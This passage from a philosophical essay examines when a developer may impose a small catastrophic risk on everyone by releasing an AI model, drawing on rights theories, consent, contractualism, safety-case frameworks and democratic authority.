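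The example deployment imposes the same individual risk as the river, but on 8,000 times as many people. The developer infringes no one's rights if the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and the rights of everyone alive if it is 1 in 10 million. At the first threshold, the farmer has no more complaint against the developer than Jones has against the Sunday driver. Like HSE's limit, the threshold would also let several companies each stay below it while the farmer's total risk rose well above it.

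### Permission with compensation

McCarthy gives up the threshold and accepts that people have a right against every risk, however small. He avoids paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. Suppose a man needs a drug to save his life, and a neighbour who owns plenty of it is away on holiday. The man may take what he needs, but he owes her compensation afterwards, which suggests that she had a right to the drug all along. In Thomson's terminology, he infringes her right but does not violate it, because a violation is an infringement without sufficient justification.

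Larger risks need more justification. McCarthy measures the burden a risk places on someone by its expected harm, and the good that comes of infringing her right must "sufficiently" outweigh that burden. Very little good is enough to justify a Sunday drive. Speeding might be justified only in an emergency, such as getting an injured person to hospital, and in normal circumstances no benefit would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

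This resembles the expected-value view but is more demanding. McCarthy thinks the good probably has to be much greater than the burden, and perhaps that at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses. Whoever imposes the risk also has to compensate those exposed, either with a direct payment, such as $10 for a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, or by guaranteeing full compensation if the harm occurs and paying nothing otherwise. McCarthy calls the second option the Natural Lottery Rule. He argues that if the guarantee is reliable, the person exposed ends up no worse off whether or not the harm occurs.

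He expects the Natural Lottery Rule to govern most risks because it is much easier to follow. With a risk of one in ten thousand, the payer has to pay only about once in every ten thousand cases. Nobody has to estimate the probability or find everyone who came close to being hurt. Motorists already do something similar when they buy insurance that covers people they might hit.

Smith objects that rights would count for very little if a wish for toast could justify infringing them. McCarthy accepts that some infringements are trivial, and suspects that people don't take small risks to large numbers seriously enough. He has more trouble with million-to-one roulette played on a stranger, which he distinguishes from driving on the grounds that the player intends to impose the risk while the driver merely foresees it. Smith responds with the case of a man with a broken toaster who plays the roulette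 because somebody has offered him a slice of toast for doing so. The man wants only the toast, but he is hardly better than someone who enjoys the danger.

The link between rights and compensation is also disputed. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* argues that infringing a right does not always create a duty to compensate, partly because of cases in which the infringer is blameless. A developer with an excellent safety case might claim to be blameless.

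By McCarthy's standard, the example deployment infringes 8 billion rights. He suggests that the rights of many people combine into a stronger constraint, as in the river case, though he admits that nobody has a complete theory of how. The release would then be permissible only if its benefits outweighed its 8,000 expected deaths by a wide margin. He also thinks that someone who infringes a right should ask first, unless asking would be too onerous, and asking becomes more onerous as the number of people grows. Oddly, this means that a developer might not have to consult anybody before endangering the whole world, even though it would have to consult the villagers before endangering one village.

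### Why compensation fails in a catastrophe

The Natural Lottery Rule works only if someone is left to pay compensation and someone is left to receive it. If the example deployment goes wrong, nobody will be left, so the farmer's guarantee is worthless in the only case where he could claim on it. After an ordinary fatal accident, money can at least support the victim's family, but in this case the family would be dead too.

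The guarantee could also fail in a smaller disaster. If a model killed 10 million people, the developer would owe $100 trillion at Jones's figure of $10 million per life, which is far more than any company is worth. The victims' families would go uncompensated for whatever the company could not pay.

American law explicitly allows compensation for a nuclear power accident to fall short of the damage. In the 1950s, private firms were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped total liability for a single accident at $560 million. Private insurance at first covered $60 million of that, and the federal government promised the other $500 million. Congress has since raised the cap to more than $10 billion.

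People who lived near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the cap, and a federal district court ruled it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It considered the cap a rational way to encourage private investment in nuclear energy. It also relied on the low likelihood of an accident with damages above the cap, and on Congress's commitment to take whatever action was necessary to protect the public if one occurred.

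The Court was ruling on whether Congress could constitutionally set a cap, and a lawful cap may still fail McCarthy's rule. His guarantee leaves people no worse off only if it covers their whole loss. With a cap, the neighbours had to rely on a later Congress to make up the difference. That might be reasonable after a reactor accident, or after an AI disaster confined to one region, but not after an AI disaster that killed everyone in the country, including Congress.

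The developer could try to avoid the problem by paying people in advance, which would be unusually practical in the example deployment because the developer already knows that everyone is at risk and the safety case supplies the probability. But the developer would be deciding alone that $10 per person was enough. Someone who takes a neighbour's car and leaves a fair price on the doorstep has still taken it without consent, and the neighbour may not have wanted to sell at any price.

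In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm (2018) treats the impossibility of repair as a reason not to impose a risk at all. She explores two versions of this principle. Under the first, it is wrong to risk a harm that is irreparable in principle because it would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing. Under the second, it is wrong to risk a harm that is reparable in principle but larger than anyone could realistically repair. Human extinction clearly falls under the first version. The deaths of 10 million people might fall under the second, because they could bring down too many hospitals and governments for anyone to repair the harm.

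This principle can separate the example deployment from the Sunday drive, even though each imposes a one-in-a-million risk on the individual. Jones's death would be irreversible, but it would not be the end of a kind of thing. But if the principle applied to every probability above zero, it would bring back paralysis on a larger scale. Some research on viruses carries a remote chance of an irreparable loss, and refusing to build a model that could prevent a pandemic perhaps does too. Exempting the most remote chances would again require a threshold.

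### Smith's appeal to normalcy

Smith thinks the threshold failed because it measured the wrong thing. Suppose a man picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which is loaded, and fires it at a stranger. If the stranger dies, no special explanation is needed, since one of the guns had to be loaded and this one was as likely as any other. But if a neighbour dies because someone made toast, the death does need a special explanation. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, and the cook had gone out and left something flammable beside the toaster.

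Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that explaining it requires something besides the action itself. He proposes that people have a right against actions that could harm them without anything sufficiently abnormal happening. Adding revolvers makes the stranger's death less probable but no more abnormal, so roulette infringes his right however many revolvers there are. Making toast does not infringe the neighbour's right, because it would harm the neighbour only if something sufficiently abnormal happened. Smith tentatively suggests that abnormality matters because people are not fully responsible for a harm that also required some independent factor.

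Smith acknowledges a problem with his proposal. Suppose a high fence and strict trespassing laws keep people away from the polluted river. It would be abnormal for any particular person to be poisoned, but with enough people living downstream, the chance that somebody climbs the fence and is hurt could be nearly two in three. On Smith's view, pouring the chemical into that river might infringe nobody's rights. He mentions a combined view, on which a high probability would also be enough to infringe a right, but does not develop it.

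The one-in-a-million figure is therefore not enough to show whether the example deployment infringes the farmer's right. Suppose a catastrophe could happen only if skilled attackers stole the model and two independent monitoring systems failed on the same day. A catastrophe would then need a lot of explanation, and the release might be more like making toast. Now suppose instead that training was equally likely to give the model any of a million sets of goals, one of which is lethal, and that no test can tell them apart. Releasing the model would then be like playing Russian roulette with a million chambers, and on Smith's view the developer would infringe the rights of everyone alive.

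A safety case would then have to describe how a disaster could happen as well as how likely it is. Cases built on several layers of safeguards already do some of this. It is harder to do for a new technology like advanced AI, because engineers know much less about how it normally behaves than they do about a familiar device such as a toaster.

### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson, the philosopher who developed ethical risk analysis, also starts from a right not to be exposed to any risk by others. He argues that others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers in a town, for example, endanger one another, but they all get to travel in return. A resident who doesn't drive still benefits from buses, deliveries and ambulances, so on his view drivers don't need her permission for each journey.

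A lot depends on what counts as part of the system. A developer could define it as modern technology in general, so that the benefits of vaccines and electricity offset the danger from AI. The farmer would then benefit overall even if AI gave him nothing. But if each action had to benefit everyone it endangered, few would be allowed, and the problem of paralysis would return. Hansson's condition also gives the farmer no choice about taking part, though he might prefer to stay out of a system that benefits him.

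The example deployment fails Hansson's test if only its users benefit. Sharing the benefit equally would help, but the deployment would still differ from traffic, where most adults can have the same permission to drive. If a million people each had permission to impose the deployment's risk once, and all did, the chance of extinction would be about 63%. Only a few developers could ever have such a permission, so the farmer cannot receive a similar one in return.

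A defender could reply that few people fly airliners or run power stations either, and that the public accepts those risks in exchange for travel and electricity. This seems fair, but it means the developer has to show that the benefits will reach the farmer, since he gets nothing else in return.

### Whose consent counts

The developer could instead try to show that the farmer has consented. Actual consent requires a person to agree freely and to understand what she is agreeing to, as a patient does before an operation. If one person in a billion refused the example deployment, eight people would refuse, and on a strict view any one refusal would block it. Infants could not consent. Unless a political institution can consent on people's behalf, requiring universal consent would in practice forbid the release.

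Banning actions that carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is less absurd than banning toast, because very few actions carry that risk and ordinary life would barely change. The paralysis problem is therefore a much better argument against requiring consent to everyday risks than against requiring it for this one. But under the ban, some people might die sooner than they would have with the model's help.

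A company might argue that whatever its users agreed to counts as consent to the risk. Under an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, a person who consents to a risk suffers no legal wrong from it. In English law, a defendant who relies on this maxim must show that the claimant both knew the nature and extent of the risk and agreed, in words or by conduct, to give up any claim. Consent also covers only the risks a person agreed to, so a boxer who accepts his opponent's punches has not accepted being hit with an iron bar.

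In *Morris v Murray* (1990), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a passenger who had gone flying with a drunk pilot and survived the crash. He had driven the pilot to the airfield and helped to start the engine, and the court held that he had accepted the risk. If the plane had hit a house, his consent would not have defeated a claim by the family inside.

A user who accepts the developer's terms of service has at most consented to the risk as that passenger did, and probably hasn't, since few users know how large the residual risk is. Even if a billion users read the safety case, understood it and agreed, they would give up only their own complaints. The other 7 billion people, including the farmer, would still have theirs.

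Tacit consent is agreement that a person gives by acting in a certain way, such as boarding a train. It counts only if she knows what the action will mean and could reasonably do something else. The philosopher David Hume made this point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who had been carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. The farmer has even less choice, because he has nowhere to go to escape the risk. He also doesn't consent by failing to object to a product he may never have heard of.

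Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if someone asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient cannot be asked, would almost certainly want the operation, and is the one it is meant to benefit. The developer, however, can ask the farmer, and most of the benefit may go to other people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The developer's claim that the farmer would agree can establish at most that he has good reasons to agree.

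Such reasons may matter even if they are not consent. *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* (Erman and Möller, 2018) describes contractualist theories as allowing a risk only if everyone concerned could, at least in principle, agree to it. Under such a theory, the developer would need to justify the risk to the farmer himself, and could not simply point to the gains of a billion users.

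## The view that the risk must be justifiable to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known contractualist theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is permissible only if it is allowed by a principle that nobody affected could reasonably reject. For the example deployment, the principle might be that a company may release a useful model if the residual risk is no more than one in a million.

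The test is whether the farmer has a good enough reason to refuse the release. His actual opinion doesn't settle this, since he might refuse out of spite, or agree because nobody told him about the risk. A single stubborn person therefore can't block the release, though he could if everyone had to consent.

### Comparing complaints instead of adding them

Two rules limit what counts as a reasonable rejection. People may object only to how a principle would affect someone in their position, so the farmer can't cite the total number of deaths. They also can't reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. In practice, a contractualist identifies the strongest individual complaint against each option and chooses the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

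*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells an example of Scanlon's. An accident in a television transmitter room has left a worker suffering extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the signal for 15 minutes, while millions of people are watching a World Cup match. Scanlon compares the worker with each viewer separately, rather than adding up the viewers' small annoyances, which could outweigh the worker's pain if there were enough viewers. No viewer would lose more than 15 minutes of football, so the colleagues should interrupt the signal. This reasoning respects the separateness of persons, since nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance.

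Contractualists also need a way to measure complaints. On one reading of Scanlon, which Voorhoeve calls the Complaint Model, a person's complaint is stronger the worse off she would be and the more she would lose compared with the outcome best for her. A loss of $10 would then give a poor farmer a stronger complaint than a rich user.

### Mass Vaccination

Contractualists disagree about what to compare when the effects of an act are uncertain. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) illustrates this with a case called Mass Vaccination, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines.

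| Vaccine | Result | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 0 | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| Random | Each child has an independent 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy | 1,000 | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Selective | 1,000 known children die because of their genes, and the rest stay healthy | 1,000 | Certain death | Death |

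Ex ante contractualists judge the vaccines by each child's prospects beforehand. They discount a complaint by the probability of the harm, so a complaint about a 0.1% chance of death is one-thousandth as strong as a complaint about certain death. They rank the random vaccine first, the paralysing one second and the selective one third.

Ex post contractualists judge the vaccines by how children will foreseeably fare. Among a million children, at least one is practically certain to die because the random vaccine fails. That child will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists choose the paralysing vaccine over the other two.

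Frick defends the ex ante choice by considering one child at a time. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with numbers. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The random vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for her, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child. A doctor could honestly tell the parents of a child who died that the vaccine had been the best choice for that child on the evidence available. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick's work.

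### The problem of unidentified victims

Rüger supposes that doctors have found the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine would fail, but that a computer fault has erased the names. As far as anyone now knows, each child has a 0.1% chance of dying, as with the random vaccine. Frick's view would allow doctors to use the selective vaccine now and forbid it again if somebody recovered the records, even though the same children would die either way.

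In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of which have extra-heavy glass. He will either shoot at the weaker box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring those hostages but killing nobody. The disfigurement would reduce the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that a woman, Zeta, is in the weaker box, a contractualist should save her, because her complaint is far stronger than any other hostage's.

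Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Shooting at the weak box gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, while shooting at the others gives 9.52. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let the person in the weak box die. With 20 hostages, the same calculation would save that person, even though nobody's injury would change. Rüger concludes that the ex ante view brings back the kind of adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid.

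Steuwer agrees that Frick attaches too much importance to names. He asks whether the victim is already fixed when somebody makes the decision. The person in the weak box is a particular person, even if nobody knows who she is, and shooting at that box is certain to kill her, so she has a full-strength complaint. If an indeterministic process chose the victim after the decision, nobody would face certain death beforehand, and everyone's complaint would be small. Steuwer calls victims who are already fixed "doomed" and those chosen later "luckless".

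He supports the distinction with a story about an Allied air base in the Pacific during the Second World War, where pilots had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. A rejected plan would have sent half of them out with more bombs and too little fuel to return, so that the other half could stay safe. This would have doubled the overall survival rate but left the pilots chosen to fly with no chance of surviving. The source of the story could not vouch for it, but many people do find such a plan worse than one that gives every pilot some chance.

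Rüger doubts that objective chances of this kind exist, since physics may already determine every outcome. Steuwer replies that a coin toss can still be a matter of chance at the level of human decisions, because nobody can choose the force of a toss precisely enough to fix the result.

Steuwer's distinction could matter a great deal to an AI developer. If a medical model's advice would kill 8,000 people who share an undetected condition, each of them would have a complaint against certain death. If random faults caused the same number of deaths, nobody would have more than a tiny complaint.

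The example deployment is harder to classify. Training may already have settled whether the model will kill everyone, in which case the one-in-a-million figure only measures the developer's ignorance. But the farmer can't claim to be doomed, because in all likelihood nobody is. In Steuwer's cases of doomed victims, somebody is certain to die, so it isn't clear how strong the farmer's complaint would be on Steuwer's view.

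Scanlon had a different worry, that the ex ante view could permit doctors to experiment on a few people chosen at random. A rule allowing this could improve everyone's prospects beforehand, because most people would gain from the research and few would suffer. Frick replies that each step must be justifiable at the time someone takes it. When doctors strap down an unwilling subject, they can no longer tell her that the odds are in her favour. By the same reasoning, a developer that discovered a serious fault after release couldn't justify keeping the model running by pointing to the original one-in-a-million estimate.

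### The problem of banning too much

The usual objection to the ex post view is that it would forbid many ordinary activities. Over enough years, aviation will kill somebody on the ground, and large building projects will kill workers. If those deaths are not discounted for how unlikely each one was beforehand, they outweigh any individual's interest in a quicker journey or a new bridge.

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, cites the philosopher Sune Holm among the defenders of the ex post view. Holm defends the argument that a victim's complaint counts in full if somebody was certain to be harmed. He replies to the worry about aviation that activities like flying also save lives and prevent other serious burdens, so banning them would leave some people with equally strong complaints. This reply works well for ambulances, which occasionally kill pedestrians but save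 more patients. It doesn't help with Mass Vaccination, because the paralysing vaccine would already save every life.

Frick also finds it odd that whether someone has a complaint could depend on how many others take the same gamble. Suppose a girl called Clara is the only patient, chooses the random vaccine and dies. She has no complaint, because the gamble was a good one for her. On the ex post view, a child who takes the same gamble alongside 999,999 others does have a complaint if she dies.

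Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. He compares how people fare afterwards, but lets them complain about the risks they faced as well as any harm they suffered. A man who survives Russian roulette can complain of the risk, and a man who dies can complain of his death as well. Under the paralysing vaccine, every child can complain of a paralysed leg and of having faced a 100% risk of it. A child who dies under the random vaccine can complain of death and of having faced a 0.1% risk of it. If complaints about risk are weighty enough, the paralysed child has the stronger combined complaint, and doctors should use the random vaccine after all.

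Rüger's figures give an idea of how weighty they would have to be. Paralysis costs a child 2 units and death costs 10. If a complaint about risk counts for $k$ times the expected harm, the random vaccine wins when

$$2+2k > 10+0.01k,$$

or when $k$ is just over 4. The paralysed child would then be complaining once about her leg, and again, four times as strongly, about having been certain to lose the use of it. This looks like counting the same injury twice. Suikkanen points out that his view can match whichever verdicts turn out to be right, depending on how much weight risks receive. The cost of that flexibility is that the theory gives little guidance to somebody who doesn't already know the right verdict.

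His approach, like Rowe's, lets the farmer complain even if the catastrophe never happens, though the complaint may be a small one.

### Independent deaths and a shared catastrophe

Ex ante and ex post contractualists also disagree about whether the example deployment's shared risk is easier to justify than independent risks with the same 8,000 expected deaths.

Steuwer makes this comparison on a smaller scale. He imagines two ways of averting a disaster, each of which exposes every one of 40 million Californians to a one in 40 million risk of death. In the case he calls Guns, a separate gun points at each person and may fire independently of the others, so the chance that at least one person dies is 63%. In Gas, a chemical reaction kills all 40 million or nobody.

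An ex ante contractualist treats Guns and Gas alike, because each person's prospects are identical in both. An ex post contractualist has to account for the possibility, in both cases, that nobody will die. Steuwer suggests ranking people by how badly they fare in each possible outcome, then discounting the complaint of whoever is worst off by the chance that this person is unharmed. The worst-off Californian has a 63% chance of dying in Guns, but only a one in 40 million chance in Gas.

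Steuwer doesn't apply this method to AI or to the whole world, but the calculation carries over. If 8 billion people face independent one-in-a-million risks, the chance that at least one dies is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{8\times10^{9}}\approx 1-e^{-8{,}000},$$

which is as close to certainty as makes no difference. If everyone's fate is linked, the chance is one in a million.

| | Independent risks | Shared catastrophe |
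|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Almost certain | 1 in a million |
| Strongest ex ante complaint, where certain death = 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Strongest discounted ex post complaint | Almost 1 | 0.000001 |

On the ex ante view, the farmer has no more reason to reject the risk of extinction than the risk of scattered deaths. On the discounted ex post view, the strongest complaint against the extinction risk is about a million times weaker than the strongest complaint against scattered deaths. A developer could therefore remove nearly all of the complaint against scattered deaths by linking the risks so that either everyone dies or no one does, even though this makes no one safer. Anyone who thinks extinction is especially bad will think the complaint against it should be the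 stronger of the two.

An ex post contractualist could multiply each complaint by the number of people who share it. Eight billion complaints of one-millionth each come to 8,000, which would give the shared catastrophe the same weight as the scattered deaths. But this adds complaints together, and Steuwer argues that anyone who allows that here has no good reason to forbid it in the transmitter room case.

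Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, accepts that equal expected losses can call for different treatment. Contractualists owe a justification to actual people, so Zameska gives priority to positions that somebody is known to occupy. The developer can be practically certain that some real person will be a victim if the risks are independent, but with the shared catastrophe there will probably be no victim. This makes the lower ranking of the extinction risk less arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why extinction would be worse than 8,000 separate deaths.

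Steuwer also objects that what the ex post view permits can depend on who makes the decision. Suppose a slightly risky chemical would save every Californian from losing a finger. If the state releases it, somebody will probably die. If Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, releases it alone, the chance of a death there is only about 1%. The ex post view could therefore allow every county to do what it forbids the state to do. Likewise, if the risks were independent, a developer could split a worldwide release into 8 million releases to villages of 1,000 people, each with a 0.1% chance of a death.

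Scanlon's emphasis on general principles offers a way to avoid this problem. A principle that lets every village go ahead with its release would almost certainly lead to thousands of deaths, so a contractualist can reject it even though each release looks harmless. The same reasoning strengthens the farmer's complaint about shared catastrophes, because a principle that allows one such release allows many, and his total risk grows with each.

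### People who bear the risk and get little back

In Mass Vaccination, every child takes the risk and hopes to benefit, whereas the farmer may get nothing. Even so, an ex ante contractualist might approve the release. If a user would lose $100 worth of benefits without the model and the farmer's risk amounts to $10, the user has the stronger complaint, however many farmers there are. The exception is when the farmer is so poor that $10 matters more to him than $100 does to the user.

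In a more extreme case, the model would save one patient from certain death and benefit nobody else. Each of the other 8 billion people has a complaint only a millionth as strong as hers. If the developer may not add those complaints together, it should release the model, accepting 8,000 expected deaths to save one life. The discounted ex post view gives the same answer when the catastrophe is shared. The ban on adding complaints was meant to stop many people's weaker complaints from outweighing one person's stronger complaint, but here it exposes almost everyone to the risk to save one person.

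Frick recognises the problem in a case about mining. A mine's owners can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on reducing other miners' future risk of death from 3% to 1%. On the ex ante view, they should rescue the trapped miner however many others there are. With 1,000 others, choosing the rescue would mean an expected 20 more deaths among them, and Frick thinks a view that requires this is too extreme. He concludes that other moral considerations, such as the total loss of life, must sometimes override what people owe to each individual.

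Rüger objects that a theory supplemented in this way can escape any counterexample. Steuwer is more sympathetic, and compares the supplement to the common belief that rights give way when respecting them would lead to a catastrophe. If Frick and Steuwer are right, a release could be wrong even though no individual had a strong enough complaint to reject it.

The farmer has a stronger objection if there is a safer way to produce the benefit. Contractualists can say that a person may reject a risk when a similar benefit is available at lower risk. The farmer might therefore reject a release today if users could soon have a safer version, depending on how much they would lose by waiting.

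A person exposed to a risk might also ask for compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path but never flies. He has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of serious injury from falling debris. Ten million people are in his position, so about ten of them will be hurt. Jeb is one of them, and loses his left arm.

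Suppose $500,000 would make up for the injury. An airline could promise to pay that sum to anyone it injured, or it could pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and nothing more. Both offers have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral person has no reason beforehand to prefer the promise. If the airline raised the advance payment to $1, that person should prefer the advance payment. On the ex ante view, the airline could then tell Jeb after the accident that it owed him nothing further, which Endörfer calls callous.

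An ex ante contractualist can reply that people have a duty to help Jeb whatever the airline promised. Endörfer presents a dilemma. If the duty covers everything Jeb has lost, flying leaves no victim with a serious burden, and an ex post contractualist could allow it too. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage of banning less. If the duty covers only emergency treatment, Jeb still lacks the money for an artificial arm, and leaving him in that position is still callous.

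Endörfer prefers the ex post view, on which full compensation can make a risky activity permissible. He accepts that no payment can make up for death. He thinks people may have to give up an activity that is almost certain to kill somebody if no one would lose anything comparable by stopping it. Independent risks from an AI model would fall under that rule. The example deployment would not, because it is very unlikely to kill anyone, and Endörfer allows ex post contractualists to discount harms that are not foreseeable in this sense.

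The farmer has one objection that doesn't depend on how likely the harm is. Endörfer imagines a man who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, fires at strangers' legs and fully compensates anyone he hits. People could reject a principle that allowed this because of the kind of conduct it is, as they could reject discrimination or threats to their autonomy. The farmer might say the same about a private company that risks his life without asking him. This objection seems more promising than one about a very small risk, but he would have to explain why it applies to the developer and not to every airline.

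### People who will never be born

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. On the expected-value view, this could make the loss many thousands of times greater. For a contractualist, it may count for nothing, because a complaint has to belong to somebody, and people who are never born have no burdens to complain of.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defended this conclusion in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017). She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause living people pain or early death, and cause them psychological suffering. She argued that contractualists can count only the harms to people who exist, because the value of civilisation is not a personal reason and nobody has a complaint about never having been born.

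It follows that if everyone alive freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, humanity could die out without wronging anyone. Some people take this as proof that the theory leaves something out. Others find it less strange than the idea that people wrong their possible children by not having them. Either way, this conclusion doesn't excuse the developer, because the example deployment would kill 8 billion people who already exist and have plans.

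If a model damaged the climate or destroyed most governments without killing everyone, later generations would live with the results. Releasing it might also change who was born, since it would affect when and with whom people had children. Contractualists can still take account of these generations by asking what anyone living in such conditions would have reason to reject. Oddly, this means that a disaster with survivors can leave complaints among future people that extinction does not, because after extinction no one else is born.

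### Ethics assurance and the BIG argument

Porter and colleagues at the University of York have tried to build questions of this kind into safety cases. They designed PRAISE, a template for an ethics assurance argument in which developers defend a system's ethical acceptability with explicit claims and evidence. The template covers benefit, avoidance of harm and respect for human autonomy, and requires a further claim that the system distributes benefits and risks justly. Their worked example is a robotaxi service in a city centre.

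*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes this template part of a larger structure. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The developer writes an ethics argument, an argument for the safety of the whole system, and arguments about any purpose-built or general-purpose models inside it. Claims in one argument can affect the others. For example, a hospital system that recommends treatment for sepsis might suggest a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's is already high. The clinical claim that this won't happen depends on a technical claim that engineers penalised the model for such recommendations during training.

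In the ethics argument, developers set out how trade-offs may be "justified, understood and accepted by affected stakeholders or their representatives". For the example deployment, the developer would have to list the farmer among the stakeholders, state what he gains and risks, and explain why that trade-off is fair to him. Claiming that the model's total benefits exceed its total risks would not be enough. Reviewers could challenge this reasoning just as they challenge a capability test.

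This would improve on a top claim that gives only a probability, but it would be much harder for a frontier model than for a robotaxi service. A taxi company can identify its passengers, other road users and local residents, and hold meetings with them. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how people will use it, and if the worst outcome is global, everyone is a stakeholder. The developer would also have to choose between describing each person's risk beforehand and describing the likely victims, and the dispute over Mass Vaccination shows that this choice can reverse the verdict.

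Acceptance also differs from Scanlon's test. People sometimes accept terms they could reasonably reject, perhaps because they are poor or badly informed, and sometimes refuse fair terms. Even if most stakeholders accepted the release, the developer would still have to justify the risk to those who refused. It could hardly ask 8 billion people, so it would have to rely on representatives. Habli and colleagues give regulators as an example, assuming that a regulator has the standing to accept a risk on the farmer's behalf.

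## The view that public authorities can accept risk for everyone

When a regulator licenses a nuclear reactor, it accepts a risk on behalf of everyone who lives nearby, including people who opposed the plant. Most people think it can do this without asking each resident. If they are right, the developer may not need the farmer's own consent, as long as the right public body approves the release.

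The argument for this view starts with decisions that have to be the same for everyone. A town can't set a speed limit of 20 miles per hour for its cautious residents and 40 for the rest on the same road. Similarly, half the world can't bear the example deployment's risk while the other half avoids it. Requiring unanimity would be unfair, because it would always favour whoever preferred the status quo. If any resident could veto a lower speed limit, one fast driver could force everyone else to live with faster traffic.

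Somebody therefore has to decide for people who disagree. In a majority vote after open debate, each person's opinion counts the same. A dissenter who refuses to accept the result is asking for her judgement to count for more than anyone else's. She may be right about the risk, but her opponents also think they are right.

### Christiano and public equality

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano has developed this argument in detail. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he explains that justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally, but people disagree about what that involves. A government must therefore treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves, not just by its own private judgment. Christiano calls this public equality. An equal vote achieves it, since the losers can see that they had as much say as the winners.

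Public equality also limits what a majority may do. If an assembly's decision clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights, such as the right to vote or freedom of conscience, it has no authority, because it denies the equality that gives majority decisions their authority. Even a small violation is enough, and Christiano gives the example of a law that stops one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. But a law can be seriously unjust in ways that are open to dispute and still bind people, so a dissenter isn't exempt from a decision merely because she argues that it is unfair to her.

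Christiano thinks equal votes are especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes. Members of a modern state usually do, because nearly all their basic interests depend on the same laws, courts, schools and public services. The example deployment fits this condition only partly, because everyone alive has an equal stake in avoiding the catastrophe but not in the benefits.

### Estlund on experts and wrongful refusal

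David Estlund points out in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that equal treatment can't fully explain why people respect democratic decisions. A coin toss also gives everyone equal influence, since no one has any, but hardly anyone would accept a reactor licence issued that way. Estlund concludes that people respect democratic decisions partly because voters and their representatives, after discussion, do better than chance.

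Estlund argues that expertise does not by itself give anyone authority over others. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A developer with a good safety case could claim to be the leading expert on its own model, but on his view that would not entitle it to make risky decisions for everyone. People can also reasonably doubt who the experts are, so Estlund looks for a procedure whose merits everyone could accept, apart from those whose objections are, for instance, crazy or vicious. Among the procedures that pass this test, he favours the one that makes the best decisions, provided that it does better than chance.

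Estlund models democratic authority on the jury trial. A jailer who thinks a jury has convicted an innocent prisoner may not unlock the cell, because a fair and reasonably reliable procedure produced the verdict. Mistaken democratic laws can bind people in the same way. He accepts that this authority has moral limits, and says that no vote could authorise boiling criminals in oil.

Doing better than chance is a low standard for catastrophic risks. Suppose 90% of the releases that developers propose are safe enough. A regulator would beat chance if 95% of the releases it approved were safe enough, but one approval in 20 would still be a mistake. People might accept that error rate for road schemes, which a later government can change, but they could reasonably demand much greater accuracy from a regulator that approves risks of extinction.

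Estlund also has to explain how a procedure can bind someone who never agreed to it. He imagines a flight attendant organising help for the injured after a plane crash. She tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and he refuses. Joe is wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks he can't escape a duty to obey by behaving badly. His refusal is void, much as consent given under threat is void, so the attendant has the same authority over him as if he had agreed. If she sends him for bandages, he should go, even if he correctly believes they ought to find water first. Estlund makes an exception for mistakes with especially high stakes.

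He calls this normative consent. It doesn't require anyone to ask Joe first, because asking would give him no real choice if he had a duty to obey whether he said yes or no. By the same reasoning, a defender of public approval could argue that the farmer would be wrong to refuse the authority of a fair and competent regulator, so the regulator can accept the risk for him.

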